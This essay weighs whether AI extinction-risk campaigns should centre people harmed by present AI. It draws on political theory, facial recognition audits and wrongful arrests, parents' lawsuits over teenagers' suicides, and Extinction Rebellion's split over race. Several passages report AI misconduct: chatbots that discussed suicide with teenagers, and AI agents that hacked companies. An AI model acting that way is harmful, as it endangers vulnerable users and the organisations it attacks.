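Wells-Jensen and Beard suggest that people underestimate such knowledge. Wells-Jensen, who is blind, once visited a school drama class in which students improvised a scene with a blind companion in a burning living room. In every version, somebody rescued the blind character. But in a real fire the lights may fail and smoke makes eyesight unreliable, so the person used to moving about without seeing might well be the best guide. Wells-Jensen and Beard argue that prisoners, and people who have lived through wars with autonomous weapons, may likewise understand the dangers of AI better than technical experts do.

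They also think that disabled people could make good forecasters. The best forecasters tend to be open-minded and to accept the role of chance, and they would expect people who have had to adapt to a world built for others to have these traits. As far as they know, nobody has tested this. Their claim that forecasters do better in teams with diverse perspectives is better supported, although researchers usually measure that diversity by things like expertise, affiliation, culture and values. They also mention an informal survey of readers of a blog popular with existential-risk researchers, which found unusually high rates of autism, ADHD, depression and anxiety. The field may therefore be diverse in some respects and uniform in others. Campaigners who use this argument need to say which differences would help with which problem.

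Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher at MIT, gave a more technical reason at the Stanford workshop. Developers often train an AI system to maximise a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what people want, and the system may then sacrifice whatever the proxy leaves out. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, Hadfield-Menell showed that the formal arguments for worrying about this also support letting more people take part in AI's development. A narrow group of designers will probably leave more out than a broad one. Something similar may happen when a narrow group writes a campaign's demands, since healthy people drafting a demand for a pause may not think of patients waiting for a cure.

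Deep Ganguli of Anthropic also presented some evidence at the workshop on how much outsiders' knowledge improves AI systems. A model trained on principles that members of the public had helped to write online did modestly better on tests of bias than one trained on principles written by researchers. The result is encouraging, but it concerns biased outputs rather than catastrophe.

In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), the political theorist Jane Mansbridge asked when a disadvantaged group gains from descriptive representation, meaning representation by people who share its background or experience. Part of her answer is that it can improve substantive representation, which means acting in the group's interests, whoever does it. This happens when members mistrust outsiders and speak more openly to one of their own, or when interests are "uncrystallized", so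 that no settled positions exist and a representative has to rely on experience. Mansbridge returned to this in 2023 with the example of the Black Maternal Health Caucus in the United States Congress. Its new ideas depended on having several Black women in Congress who could talk to one another, so one member alone might have achieved much less.

Most parties, unions and charities have barely begun to work out their interests in AI policy, including what they would want from a pause. This is a good reason to have members of different groups present when a campaign writes its demands, even if extinction would affect everyone equally. It does not justify giving them the final say. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that technical experts are entitled to more influence in discussion but not to extra formal power. By the same reasoning, neither a famous computer scientist nor a content moderator should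 get an extra vote.

### Motivation

McCoy argues for centring the most affected because they will fight hardest, and this reason matters more when a threat is universal. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups are bad at organising for a shared benefit, because each member will enjoy it whether or not they help. Preventing extinction is an extreme case, since everyone would benefit. By contrast, voice actors who want to change an AI clause in their contracts are few, often know each other and can soon see whether they have won.

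A campaign against extinction therefore has a practical reason to recruit people whom AI is already hurting. But the reason is purely strategic, so it applies to anyone who will do the work, who might be worried parents, retired engineers or women in general, who tend to be more concerned about AI than men. The recruits may also not stay. A voice actor who joins over a contract may leave once the contract is fixed, even though the risk of extinction is as high as before.

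### Past exclusion

Under the all-affected principle, people are entitled to a say in a decision if they will feel its effects. As Rubenstein notes, this does not account for some people having had no say in the past. A campaigner who thinks past exclusion matters needs a separate argument for it.

Mansbridge argues that where a group has a history of political subordination, seeing its members in office helps create a social meaning of "ability to rule". Where the group doubts that the political system is legitimate, it can also strengthen members' attachment to that system. Something similar probably applies to movements. A person who sees nobody like them on a march may decide that extinction is other people's concern. This argument doesn't depend on extinction being worse for one group than for another.

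Appeals to common interests can also hide whose view they reflect. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) that when citizens have to set aside their differences and think only of the common good, the outlook of privileged people tends to pass for a neutral one. Young wanted oppressed groups to have public money to organise themselves, a guarantee that policymakers would consider their proposals, and a veto over policies that affect them directly, such as a veto for women over policies on reproductive rights. A demand to pause AI development on behalf of all humanity is the sort of appeal Young distrusted, though her objection does not make the demand mistaken.

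The political scientist Dara Strolovitch found evidence of this problem among organisations that exist to help disadvantaged people. Around 2000, Strolovitch surveyed 286 national advocacy organisations in the United States that worked for women, racial minorities or people on low incomes, and interviewed officers at 40 of them. The survey compared how active the organisations were on different issues. For a women's organisation, affirmative action in higher education mainly concerned the more advantaged women, while welfare reform mainly concerned the poorest.

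The organisations were considerably less active on issues affecting disadvantaged subgroups than on those affecting advantaged ones, even though their officers sincerely wanted to represent everyone. They tended to describe the problems of disadvantaged subgroups as narrow, and those of advantaged subgroups as if most of the organisations' members shared them.

The survey covers American groups from long before today's AI campaigns, and unlike PauseAI, those groups claimed to represent a particular constituency. A campaign would also be right to call extinction universal. But Strolovitch's result is a reason for caution about treating other things as universal, such as how long a pause should last, which kinds of AI it should cover and who should bear the burden.

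Descriptive representation has drawbacks too. Mansbridge (2015), in *Should Workers Represent Workers?*, warned that it can draw attention to people's backgrounds and away from whether they have the ability and desire to promote good policies. It may also take money away from other worthwhile things. Mansbridge thinks these drawbacks are worth accepting in particular historical circumstances, which is why the 1999 article is subtitled *A Contingent "Yes"*. For an extinction campaign, the case for descriptive representation is stronger when the campaign is writing new demands, or approaching people who have reason to distrust it, than when it is choosing someone to check a technical paper.

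### Repair

People sometimes have a claim to be centred because others have wronged them. Climate politics shows how this differs from a claim based on future harm. In an argument that Fung and Gray describe, the political theorist Melissa Lane supposes that everyone on Earth is entitled to an equal share of the carbon humanity can safely emit. Rich countries have used far more than their share, so on this view they owe poor countries something for that alone, in addition to what they owe for damage from storms and floods.

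AI companies may owe similar debts to data workers who have viewed traumatic material to make models safer, and to writers and artists whose work the companies have used to train models without asking. These people would have a claim even if AI were certain to eventually kill everyone equally. If anything, their claim would be more urgent in that case, because they could only be compensated while they were still alive.

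However, the moderators' claim is against the companies, and PauseAI did not hire the moderators. A campaigner can support compensation without agreeing that the people owed it should run a campaign about extinction. AI safety organisations that take money from AI companies are in a less comfortable position, since some of that money may come from the business that harmed the moderators. Rubenstein suggests that reconciliation may sometimes require giving people extra influence as well as money, but does not try to show when.

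Some ethicists who take extinction risk seriously still worry that focusing on it diverts attention from harms AI is causing now. They argue for weighing existential risks alongside the fair distribution of AI's benefits and burdens, especially for historically disadvantaged groups. This argument is about society's priorities. It doesn't imply that every organisation must work on every problem, since different organisations can work on different ones.

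### Who picks the spokespeople

Even when there is a good reason to centre a group, somebody has to decide who speaks for it. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò argues in the essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020) that activists who say they are listening to the most affected generally defer to whoever in the room belongs to the right social category. But education, money and connections largely determine who gets into the room. For example, a Kenyan graduate at a London conference may know little about content moderation, while the moderators are at work in Nairobi. Táíwò adds that suffering does not reliably make people wise, and that deference lets everyone else avoid responsibility for reaching the right answer.

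Táíwò's essay contrasts deference with what residents of Flint, Michigan did when their water was poisoned. They worked with scientists who could prove that it contained lead, combining what they knew from living there with expertise they lacked. The essay therefore does not argue that affected people should stay out of campaigns. A campaign that followed Flint's example would focus less on who speaks at the rally and more on getting moderators, clerks and engineers to solve a problem together.

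A campaign also has power over whom it invites. Rubenstein observes that charities which promise to "amplify" other people's voices still choose which voices to amplify, and that local groups learn to say what their funders want to hear. This leads to tokenism. An extinction campaign could easily find a data worker who supports a pause and invite them to speak, but give them no say in its decisions. The campaign would look more representative without having been influenced by the opinions of other data workers.

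Hickey, in *Climate Justice and Informal Representation*, doubts that a place in negotiations is the best thing to ask for. Places are few, so groups compete for them, and the talks are often secret and far removed from most people's lives. Hickey would give more weight to informal representation of people vulnerable to climate change, through journalism, schools, local organisations and protest movements such as Greta Thunberg's school strikes. This work can reveal neglected local knowledge, change social norms and build trust in ways that official negotiators cannot. Nobody elected Thunberg, but Hickey thinks the strikes represented young people who could not vote and others threatened by climate change.

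This would suit an extinction campaign, which could represent people by reporting what they say, without needing a vote from all eight billion of them. But Hickey's category is very wide. Hickey includes documentaries, cookbooks that promote vegan food and, with some scepticism, companies' pledges to cut emissions. Hickey accepts that some of these represent people badly, but gives no clear test for telling which.

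Rubenstein finds a partial test in the work of Showing Up for Racial Justice, an American network that organises white people against racism. The network asks its members to take direction from activists of colour who answer to a wider group, and to use their own judgement when those activists are too busy to reply. Under this rule, an extinction campaign would ask for comments on its demands before publishing them, and would ask an organisation that moderators had formed and whose leaders they could vote out, rather than a moderator it happened to like. Rubenstein acknowledges that the method is hard to use where affected people have no organisation of their own. Most of the people whom extinction would kill have no such organisation.

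## Campaigns led by people harmed by present AI

People whom AI has already harmed can organise more easily because they usually know they have been harmed and can look for each other. Two of their campaigns have helped to change the law in the United States. Researchers started the campaign against facial recognition, and people whom the police had wrongly arrested later joined it. Parents whose children died by suicide lead the campaign on chatbots. Some people who work on present harms object to campaigns about extinction risk because they think these divert attention from present harms.

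### Facial recognition

When Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist, was a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, face-detection software failed to register her face until she put on a white mask. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured failures of this kind by auditing three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female.

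The standard collections of test photographs were of little use for this, because women with darker skin made up only 4.4% of the people in one and 7.4% in another. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose partly because their parliaments had many women. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, of which they counted three as lighter and three as darker. In the spring of 2017, the products made these errors:

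| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A customer who saw only the overall accuracy, between 88% and 94%, would not have noticed the problem. Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people in the photographs and accounted for at least 61% of each product's errors. To check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments were to blame, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately, since its portraits were sharp and its members had a wide range of skin types. They found much the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

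Those figures are now out of date, and Microsoft soon improved its product by balancing its training data. The audit also didn't test the task police care about, which is identifying a particular person. In December 2019 NIST, the US government's standards agency, published a much larger study of identification, using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that when the software compared two photographs, it wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, depending on the product.

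By then Buolamwini had founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which combines research, art and lobbying, and had testified to Congress. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. Boston and several other cities followed, and Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to private businesses in public places. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, while Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. The audit gave campaigners numbers to cite, but civil liberties groups and the protests were also putting pressure on cities and companies, so it is hard to say how much the audit achieved alone.

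Congress has not followed with a federal ban on government use of facial recognition. Members reintroduced a bill to ban it in 2023. *Pressley, Jayapal, Markey, Merkley Lead Colleagues on Bill to Ban Government Use* (Office of Rep. Ayanna Pressley, 2023) lists disproportionate harm to marginalised communities as one reason for the bill. Members introduced it again in September 2026, with a provision to withhold federal grants from states and cities that do not pass a matching ban. A narrower bill, described in *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026), would cover only the immigration and border agencies. Meanwhile, the border agency is extending facial recognition to every foreign traveller.

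Face recognition software has become far more accurate. According to *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, the best system in March 2026 missed a true match between two mugshots about once in 500 attempts, at a setting where it wrongly matched different people once in a million. But gaps between groups remain. In NIST's 2025 data, the ten best systems produced on average about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as many for women as for men.

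The widest gap for the top system was between West African women over 65, whom it wrongly matched in about one in 50 comparisons, and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, whom it wrongly matched in about one in 15,000. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, each comparison is between good portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. If the police compared a portrait of one person from each group with portraits of 15,000 others from the same group, at the same setting, they could expect about 300 false matches for the woman and one for the man.

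The real gaps may be smaller. FAS warns that estimates for small groups are noisy and that photographs from different countries differ in other ways besides the faces. The chief scientist of one company put the gap between racial groups in practice at about 1.5 times. But the police often work from blurred surveillance footage. The software makes many more errors on such footage, and nobody has measured the gap well there.

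Wrongful arrests also depend on what officers do with a facial recognition match. FAS counted at least nine documented cases in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded man and police steered a witness towards him. Not every victim belongs to the groups for which the software is least accurate. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and lost her home. She is now suing, and *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports her allegation that officers treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest.

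Rules on police use of face recognition vary by state. Montana and Utah require a warrant, and Maryland allows searches only for certain serious crimes. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let another wrongly arrested man's lawsuit go ahead. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

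Campaigners disagree about whether accuracy is the main issue. If the complaint is that face recognition software fails Black women, a company can answer it by collecting more photographs of them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the police to stop using the technology because it considers even fully accurate face recognition too dangerous in their hands, a view restated in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025). That argument applies to everyone who walks past a camera. Campaigners for bans have therefore opposed both a harm that falls mostly on some groups and a threat to the whole public, without having to choose between them.

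### Chatbots and children

Megan Garcia of Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI the next year over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Cynthia Montoya of Thornton, Colorado, lost her daughter Juliana, who had started using chatbots at 13 and died within a year. Lawyers and child-safety groups have helped, but the parents have led the campaign by filing the lawsuits, talking to reporters and lobbying legislators.

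In September 2025, Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a committee of the United States Senate. The following month, California passed a companion chatbot law that Garcia had supported. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine, and it allows people harmed by a violation to sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the same day, saying it might amount to a total ban on minors using such products. The Raines were still pressing for more protection in August 2026, when CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* described their campaign.

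The parents' most valuable contribution was evidence. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so researchers and officials seldom see them unless the company or the user's family hands them over. The Raines found thousands of messages on their son Adam's phone, so Matthew Raine could tell senators how a chatbot Adam had used for homework became a confidant that discussed suicide with him. Garcia told them that Character.AI had refused to let her see her son's final messages after he died.

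Such testimony can establish what a chatbot wrote to one teenager, but not how many others have had similar conversations or whether the teenager would otherwise have lived. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam Raine's death. Only the companies have the data needed to estimate how common these conversations are, so legislators who want an estimate have to make them disclose that data.

The parents' prominence has not given them control over the laws. McQue found that technology companies, including Google, were helping to draft chatbot bills in several states and seeking wording that would exempt some of their main products. A bereaved mother can be at the centre of a bill's publicity while a company's lobbyist decides which chatbots it covers. The campaign centres the parents in its message and leadership, but they have had to fight to keep their demands in the final text.

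The group these parents represent is also unusual for an argument about centring the most affected. The people most affected are children, who have seldom spoken for themselves in this campaign, and the families do not share a race or an income level. The parents' loss and what they learned from it qualify them to lead, so the case for centring them does not depend on any claim about historical oppression.

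### Why centring fits these harms

Both campaigns have named victims. Police in Florida arrested Richard Dillon in 2023 for allegedly trying to lure a child from a restaurant, even though he told them he had been more than 300 miles away. But many victims are hard to find because a suspect may never learn that software suggested their name, so it matters that Maryland requires the police to tell defence lawyers. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number of wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition at over a dozen by June 2026, a few more than the Federation of American Scientists had counted in March. Both counts are probably too low.

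Victims also know facts that expose the error. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police detained her for a carjacking, and the woman in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. No audit of error rates would have revealed that officers ignored such an obvious difference. But Buolamwini and Gebru found a pattern that no single victim could have seen. The campaign needed both kinds of knowledge, much as the residents of Flint needed scientists to test their water.

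Remedies can target the people harmed or the place where the harm happens. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested for theft, won a settlement that requires officers there to have other evidence before they put someone identified by facial recognition into a line-up. After the pharmacy chain Rite Aid wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, with more false alarms in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, federal regulators banned it from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. Someone wrongly jailed for months can receive compensation from a court and tell campaigners whether it is enough.

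Extinction has no past victims, so campaigners against it have to rely on forecasts, experiments and insiders' warnings. Victims of present AI can still contribute to an extinction campaign, for instance by describing how a company behaved once it knew that its product was dangerous. Garcia's account of the withheld messages bears on whether the public should trust AI companies to report a loss of control. That makes her a useful witness, but it does not establish that she should lead the campaign.

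### The case against extinction-risk campaigns

The best-known case for centring the most affected groups is Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023). It came from sixteen women and non-binary people who work on technology and human rights, including Timnit Gebru. They described themselves as part of the global majority, a term for people who are not white, who make up most of the world's population. A week earlier, Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to warn about AI and had received enormous coverage. Gebru had lost her own job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models. When CNN asked Hinton about earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru, he replied that her concerns were less "existential" than his.

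The signatories rejected the idea that "only wealthy white men get to decide what constitutes an existential threat". They wrote that "the present risks are existential" for refugees who lose the right to asylum because of racism in border management, and for people whom biased systems cut off from vital financial services. They asked journalists and policymakers to consult a wider range of experts and to seek guidance from the communities that technology harms most.

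Hinton used "existential" for threats to humanity's existence, while the signatories used it for threats to the existence of a person or a community. Both kinds of threat can be real at once. The signatories contrasted their own concerns with "science fiction", a description that is harder to defend now that AI agents have hacked companies. Their request for wider consultation doesn't depend on that description, because a government that takes extinction seriously still has to decide how to use AI at its borders, and Hinton has no special knowledge of asylum.

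When the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement later that month, the philosopher Émile P. Torres made the sharper accusation that powerful people care about extinction because it would kill them too, but do not sign such statements about lesser disasters that harm marginalised people. HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023) records an edited version of the remark. Torres accepts the premise of the argument from universality, that extinction would affect everyone, and uses it to explain why elites pay attention.

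This is a plausible account of motives, but it has no bearing on how likely extinction is. It also overstates how much the elite cared. The company heads who signed the statement went on building more powerful systems, so any fear for their own lives had little effect on what they did.

Torres added that marginalised groups lose either way, because they die with everyone else if advanced AI causes extinction, and go on being ignored if society devotes resources to preventing "hypothetical" dystopias. This leaves out the possibility that the danger is real and the spending averts it, in which case marginalised people survive too. Whether they would gain overall depends on how likely extinction is, how much the spending reduces that risk and what else the money would have bought. Torres's conclusion follows if extinction risk is negligible or if the money would otherwise have gone to the groups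 Torres has in mind, but neither can be taken for granted.

In *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK's AI Safety Summit*, a comment for the think tank Chatham House, Swali (2023) similarly complained that "alarmist narratives" distract from the daily harms that technology does to women. Yet much of the comment shows how catastrophic risks would themselves affect women and men differently. A biological weapon, for example, could damage reproductive health. Swali wanted the summit to widen its agenda rather than stop discussing catastrophe.

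Some prominent people who worry about extinction have replied that it outweighs other dangers from AI. In 2023, Democracy Now! asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, and he answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton told Rolling Stone that year that the prospect of digital intelligence overtaking people was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination.

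Tegmark's answer is true of the time after an extinction, but surveillance matters to the people under it now, and would have even if everyone died in ten years. Hinton's comparison is easier to defend, since a person can think extinction is worse than discrimination and still think discrimination is very bad. But if harms are judged by whether they are a "threat to humanity", a harm to one group will nearly always come second. Neither reply helps a campaigner decide how to spend the next hour, which depends on what that hour would change. Working on Detroit's police rules might achieve something definite, while an hour spent on preventing extinction has a tiny chance of achieving something enormous.

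### Race in AI safety research

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro and published in November, took the dispute into the research literature. Its theory comes from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he were the whole of humanity. Silva inferred that AI safety researchers would count as catastrophes only the harms that could reach such a man, and would leave harm to Black people to the separate field of AI ethics. Silva set out three expectations in advance, about where research on race appears, what evidence each field uses and how each describes racial harm. Silva also said which results would contradict them.

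The analysis covered the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model first sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. A second stage re-examined the 8,374 that looked like safety or ethics, and confirmed 2,182 as safety papers and 4,226 as ethics papers. Safety meant research on highly capable systems and the dangers of misuse, misalignment and loss of control.

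Safety papers rose from 0.5% of all papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers, which made up 6.0% that year. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset. None made race central, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Of the 254 papers in the two fields that focused on race, three described racial harm in safety terms. Toxicity filters are a standard safety tool, yet researchers who found that they penalised speakers of African American English presented this as an ethics problem.

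Silva concludes that all three expectations hold, and that whose harm is at stake, rather than how severe it is, separates "catastrophe" from "bias". The counts support the first conclusion better than the second. Part of the reason safety papers leave out race is that safety researchers mostly study models and seldom mention anyone, so they would omit it even if they had no view about it. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because by Silva's figures safety papers were about seven times less likely than ethics papers to mention harm to people, but nearly thirty times less likely to mention race. Part of the extra gap comes from the definitions, which assign most work on social bias to ethics. Silva acknowledges this and relies as far as possible on measures that do not depend on the label. Counting mentions of women, children or disabled people would also have helped show whether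 race is a special case.

The models read only abstracts, so they missed any discussion of race further into a paper. When a model from a different company repeated the work on a sample, the two agreed on whether to keep a paper in the study 98% of the time. They agreed on whether safety or ethics was a genuine aim of the paper 85% of the time, which is 0.46 after correction for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. One author settled 131 disagreements by hand and sided with the original labels in 96. Nobody checked for papers that both models had misread in the same way. The definition of safety matters even more than these weaknesses. Of 1,882 papers that other researchers had classed as safety under a broader definition, Silva's first stage classed only 27% as safety.

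Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, keeping control of AI systems, or biological risk. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounted for 761. Silva found the count of 28 surprising in a field justified by the risk of catastrophe, and an extinction campaigner might find it alarming. The figure probably understates concern about catastrophe, since many people who work on interpretability or alignment hope to prevent one that way, and the study left out preprints, workshops and company reports. Still, with so few papers about extinction, it is hard to argue that they have displaced work on race at these conferences.

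Research on race supports the same conclusion. Race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, or from 0.24% to 0.34% of all accepted papers. Safety research grew far faster, but without shrinking this work. Distraction could still happen outside conferences, because politicians and newspaper readers have less room for competing topics than a conference with thousands of slots. Experimenters have directly tested the separate question of whether extinction talk makes the public care less about present harms.

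The exclusion has more practical effect in companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers say what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. Silva notes that most of them require action when a model could help someone build a biological weapon or might escape control, but have no such threshold for racial discrimination. Nvidia's is an exception, since unlawful discrimination at scale triggers a review by an independent ethics committee. A campaigner who thinks extinction matters most could support the same rule at other companies, and some extinction-risk groups have sought allies partly through joint demands of this kind.

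## Extinction Rebellion's split over race and justice in the United States

Climate campaigners split over much the same question in 2020. Extinction Rebellion (XR), a protest movement that began in Britain, had told the public that climate collapse threatened everyone. Its American branch, XR US, added a demand that gave priority to Black, Indigenous and poor communities. A breakaway group, XR America, dropped that demand and called for "one people, one planet, one future" instead.

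### A threat to elites too

Carvalho and Gardner's *Extinction Rebellion* traces the movement to a strategy paper that the British activist Roger Hallam wrote in December 2017. Hallam argued that climate change differed from other causes because it threatened elites as well as everyone else. He accepted that frightening people might put most of them off, but thought it would drive 1% to 5% to act. About 1,000 people gathered outside Parliament in October 2018 to declare a rebellion. In April 2019, thousands occupied parts of central London for two weeks, and others protested in at least 34 other countries.

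XR wanted the government to tell the truth about the emergency, to reach net zero (removing as much greenhouse gas as the country emits) by 2025, and to let a citizens' assembly decide climate policy. None of these demands gave priority to any group. Hallam told a podcast in 2019 that "everyone's gonna die in the next 30 years". He credited identity politics with advancing minority rights, but complained that "it can't appeal to everyone".

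XR's message did not attract everyone either. Of the 1,032 people arrested during the April 2019 protests, 90.3% were white and five were Black. Carvalho and Gardner warn that people who volunteer for arrest may not be typical of the movement. But critics objected to the tactic of volunteering for arrest, because arrest is riskier for people whom the police already target. In May 2019, Common Dreams (2019) published an open letter, written with dozens of groups, urging the British climate movement to adopt demands "rooted in justice".

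That October, XR activists climbed onto a rush-hour train at Canning Town in east London. According to *Extinction Rebellion's Long Overdue Reckoning With Race* (Hakimi Zapata, 2020), they mainly delayed working-class people of colour, many in insecure jobs where they could be penalised for lateness. So a campaign can favour nobody in its demands and still use tactics that harm some people much more than others.

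### The fourth demand

Soon after XR US started in late 2018, its local chapters reviewed the British demands and voted to add a fourth. The version published by XR Justice, an alliance of local members, calls for "a just transition that prioritizes the most vulnerable people and indigenous sovereignty". It also calls for reparations and environmental repair "led by and for" Black people, Indigenous people, people of colour and poor communities. The demand therefore centres these groups both by putting their needs first and by having them lead part of the work.

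VICE's *A Debate Over Racism Has Split One of the World's Most Famous* reports that several activists then organised to remove the demand. Local chapters expelled them for refusing to compromise, and they helped to form XR America in the spring of 2020. The new group dropped the priority for particular groups, along with reparations and Indigenous sovereignty, but still called for fairness. Its chapter near Chicago, Extinction Rebellion Bald Eagles, wanted the government to pursue global net zero by 2030 in a way that was fair to every community, country and generation and reflected their "mutual survival interest".

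The two sides were soon fighting over a mailing list. Extinction Rebellion US's national team told supporters in *XR US National Team's Statement on XR America* (2020) that a "non-affiliated splinter group" had emailed more than 46,000 of them without the team's consent. It alleged that XR UK's technical staff had given two XR America members access to the list because of a fraud. The American organisers already distrusted XR UK. The radio programme Clearing the FOG (2020) interviewed two of them that March and told listeners that XR UK was working to undermine what the organisers had achieved on justice.

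### Logan and Foytlin

Jonathan Logan, one of XR America's founders, told VICE that "if we don't solve climate change, Black lives don't matter". He said the same of LGBTQ people and the #MeToo movement, and added that there was no time to argue about social justice. Max Tegmark made a similar argument about AI when he said that nothing else will matter once everyone is extinct. Logan presumably meant that a climate collapse would wipe out whatever other movements had won. That gives those movements a reason to care about the climate, but it is a reason to drop the fourth demand only if the demand would slow work on emissions.

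XR believed it had to mobilise 3.5% of the population, which the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, quoted in Peace News' *XR*, estimated at about 11.5 million Americans. Logan argued that XR could reach this number only as a "big tent" that made no judgements about race, class, politics or religion. He gave the example of a Nebraska wheat farmer who is a born-again Christian and supports Donald Trump. If the farmer accepted climate science and would fight for his grandchildren, Logan wanted him to have a chance to take part. XR US's principles welcomed everyone, so the farmer could have joined, but he would have had to campaign for reparations that he might well oppose.

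Cherri Foytlin, who is Diné and Latina, accepted a friend's invitation to join the national team of XR US because of the fourth demand. "I wouldn't have joined otherwise," she told VICE. She had been a newspaper reporter in Louisiana when the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, had later lost nearly everything in floods that reached her house two years in a row, and had helped set up a camp against an oil pipeline. She asked of XR America's approach, "Who, and how many, does that strategy leave behind?"

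Either wording would lose someone, whether Logan's farmer or Foytlin. The farmer was hypothetical, whereas Foytlin was an experienced organiser who had joined, but one recruit is not enough to tell which wording would attract more people.

VICE cited polls by the Yale Program on Climate Communication showing that, in April 2020, 69% of Latinos and 57% of African Americans were alarmed or concerned about global warming, compared with 49% of white people. An earlier Yale study found that 11% of Republicans supported nonviolent civil disobedience over the climate and 7% would consider taking part. About 30% of Democrats might have been open to it.

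These figures undermine Logan's claim that XR needed conservatives to reach 3.5%. If Democrats and Republicans each make up a third of American adults, 30% of Democrats is 10% of all adults, nearly three times the target. 7% of Republicans is a little over 2% of all adults, so there are some people like the farmer. Far fewer people join a protest than tell a pollster they might, but that applies to both parties.

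The polls are weaker evidence for the fourth demand. They show that many Black and Latino Americans were worried about the climate, but not that they wanted reparations in a climate campaign or would stay away from one that left them out. White people are about 60% of the population, so worried white people still outnumber worried Black and Latino people combined. Finding out whether the demand gains more supporters than it loses requires showing people campaigns with and without it, as some experimenters have since done.

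The climate journalist Wen Stephenson instead made a historical argument to VICE. He said the American climate movement only began to build power once it talked about justice, and pointed to the fight against the Keystone XL pipeline, the push for institutions to sell their fossil fuel shares, and the Green New Deal. In each case, people had accused activists of being divisive. These examples show that campaigns can grow despite being called divisive, but the pipeline and divestment campaigns also had unusually definite targets, so it is unclear how much talking about justice contributed.

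Julian Brave NoiseCat, of the think tank Data for Progress, told VICE that clean air and clean water were about the most popular policies a Democrat could run on, and that they had come out of the environmental justice movement, which Foytlin's work is part of. This suggests a way around the dispute, since affected communities can lead a campaign, or write its demands, and still ask for something that a farmer in Nebraska also wants.

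XR Justice argued that no climate movement could succeed without centring justice, because injustice had caused the crisis. This claim is too strong, since a government could in principle cut emissions without paying reparations to anyone. A more modest version is easier to defend. People who live beside refineries and pipelines have often fought them for years, so a new campaign that alienates them loses experienced allies.

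### The 3.5% figure

XR US and XR America disagreed about whom to recruit, but both aimed for 3.5% of the population. Extinction Rebellion UK's *Our Principles and Values* says that no regime in the twentieth century withstood an uprising in which "up to 3.5%" of the people actively participated. Taken literally, "up to" would mean that an uprising of any smaller size would also succeed. XR US said on its website that research showed "conclusively" that governments give in or collapse when 3.5% of the population keep up their resistance.

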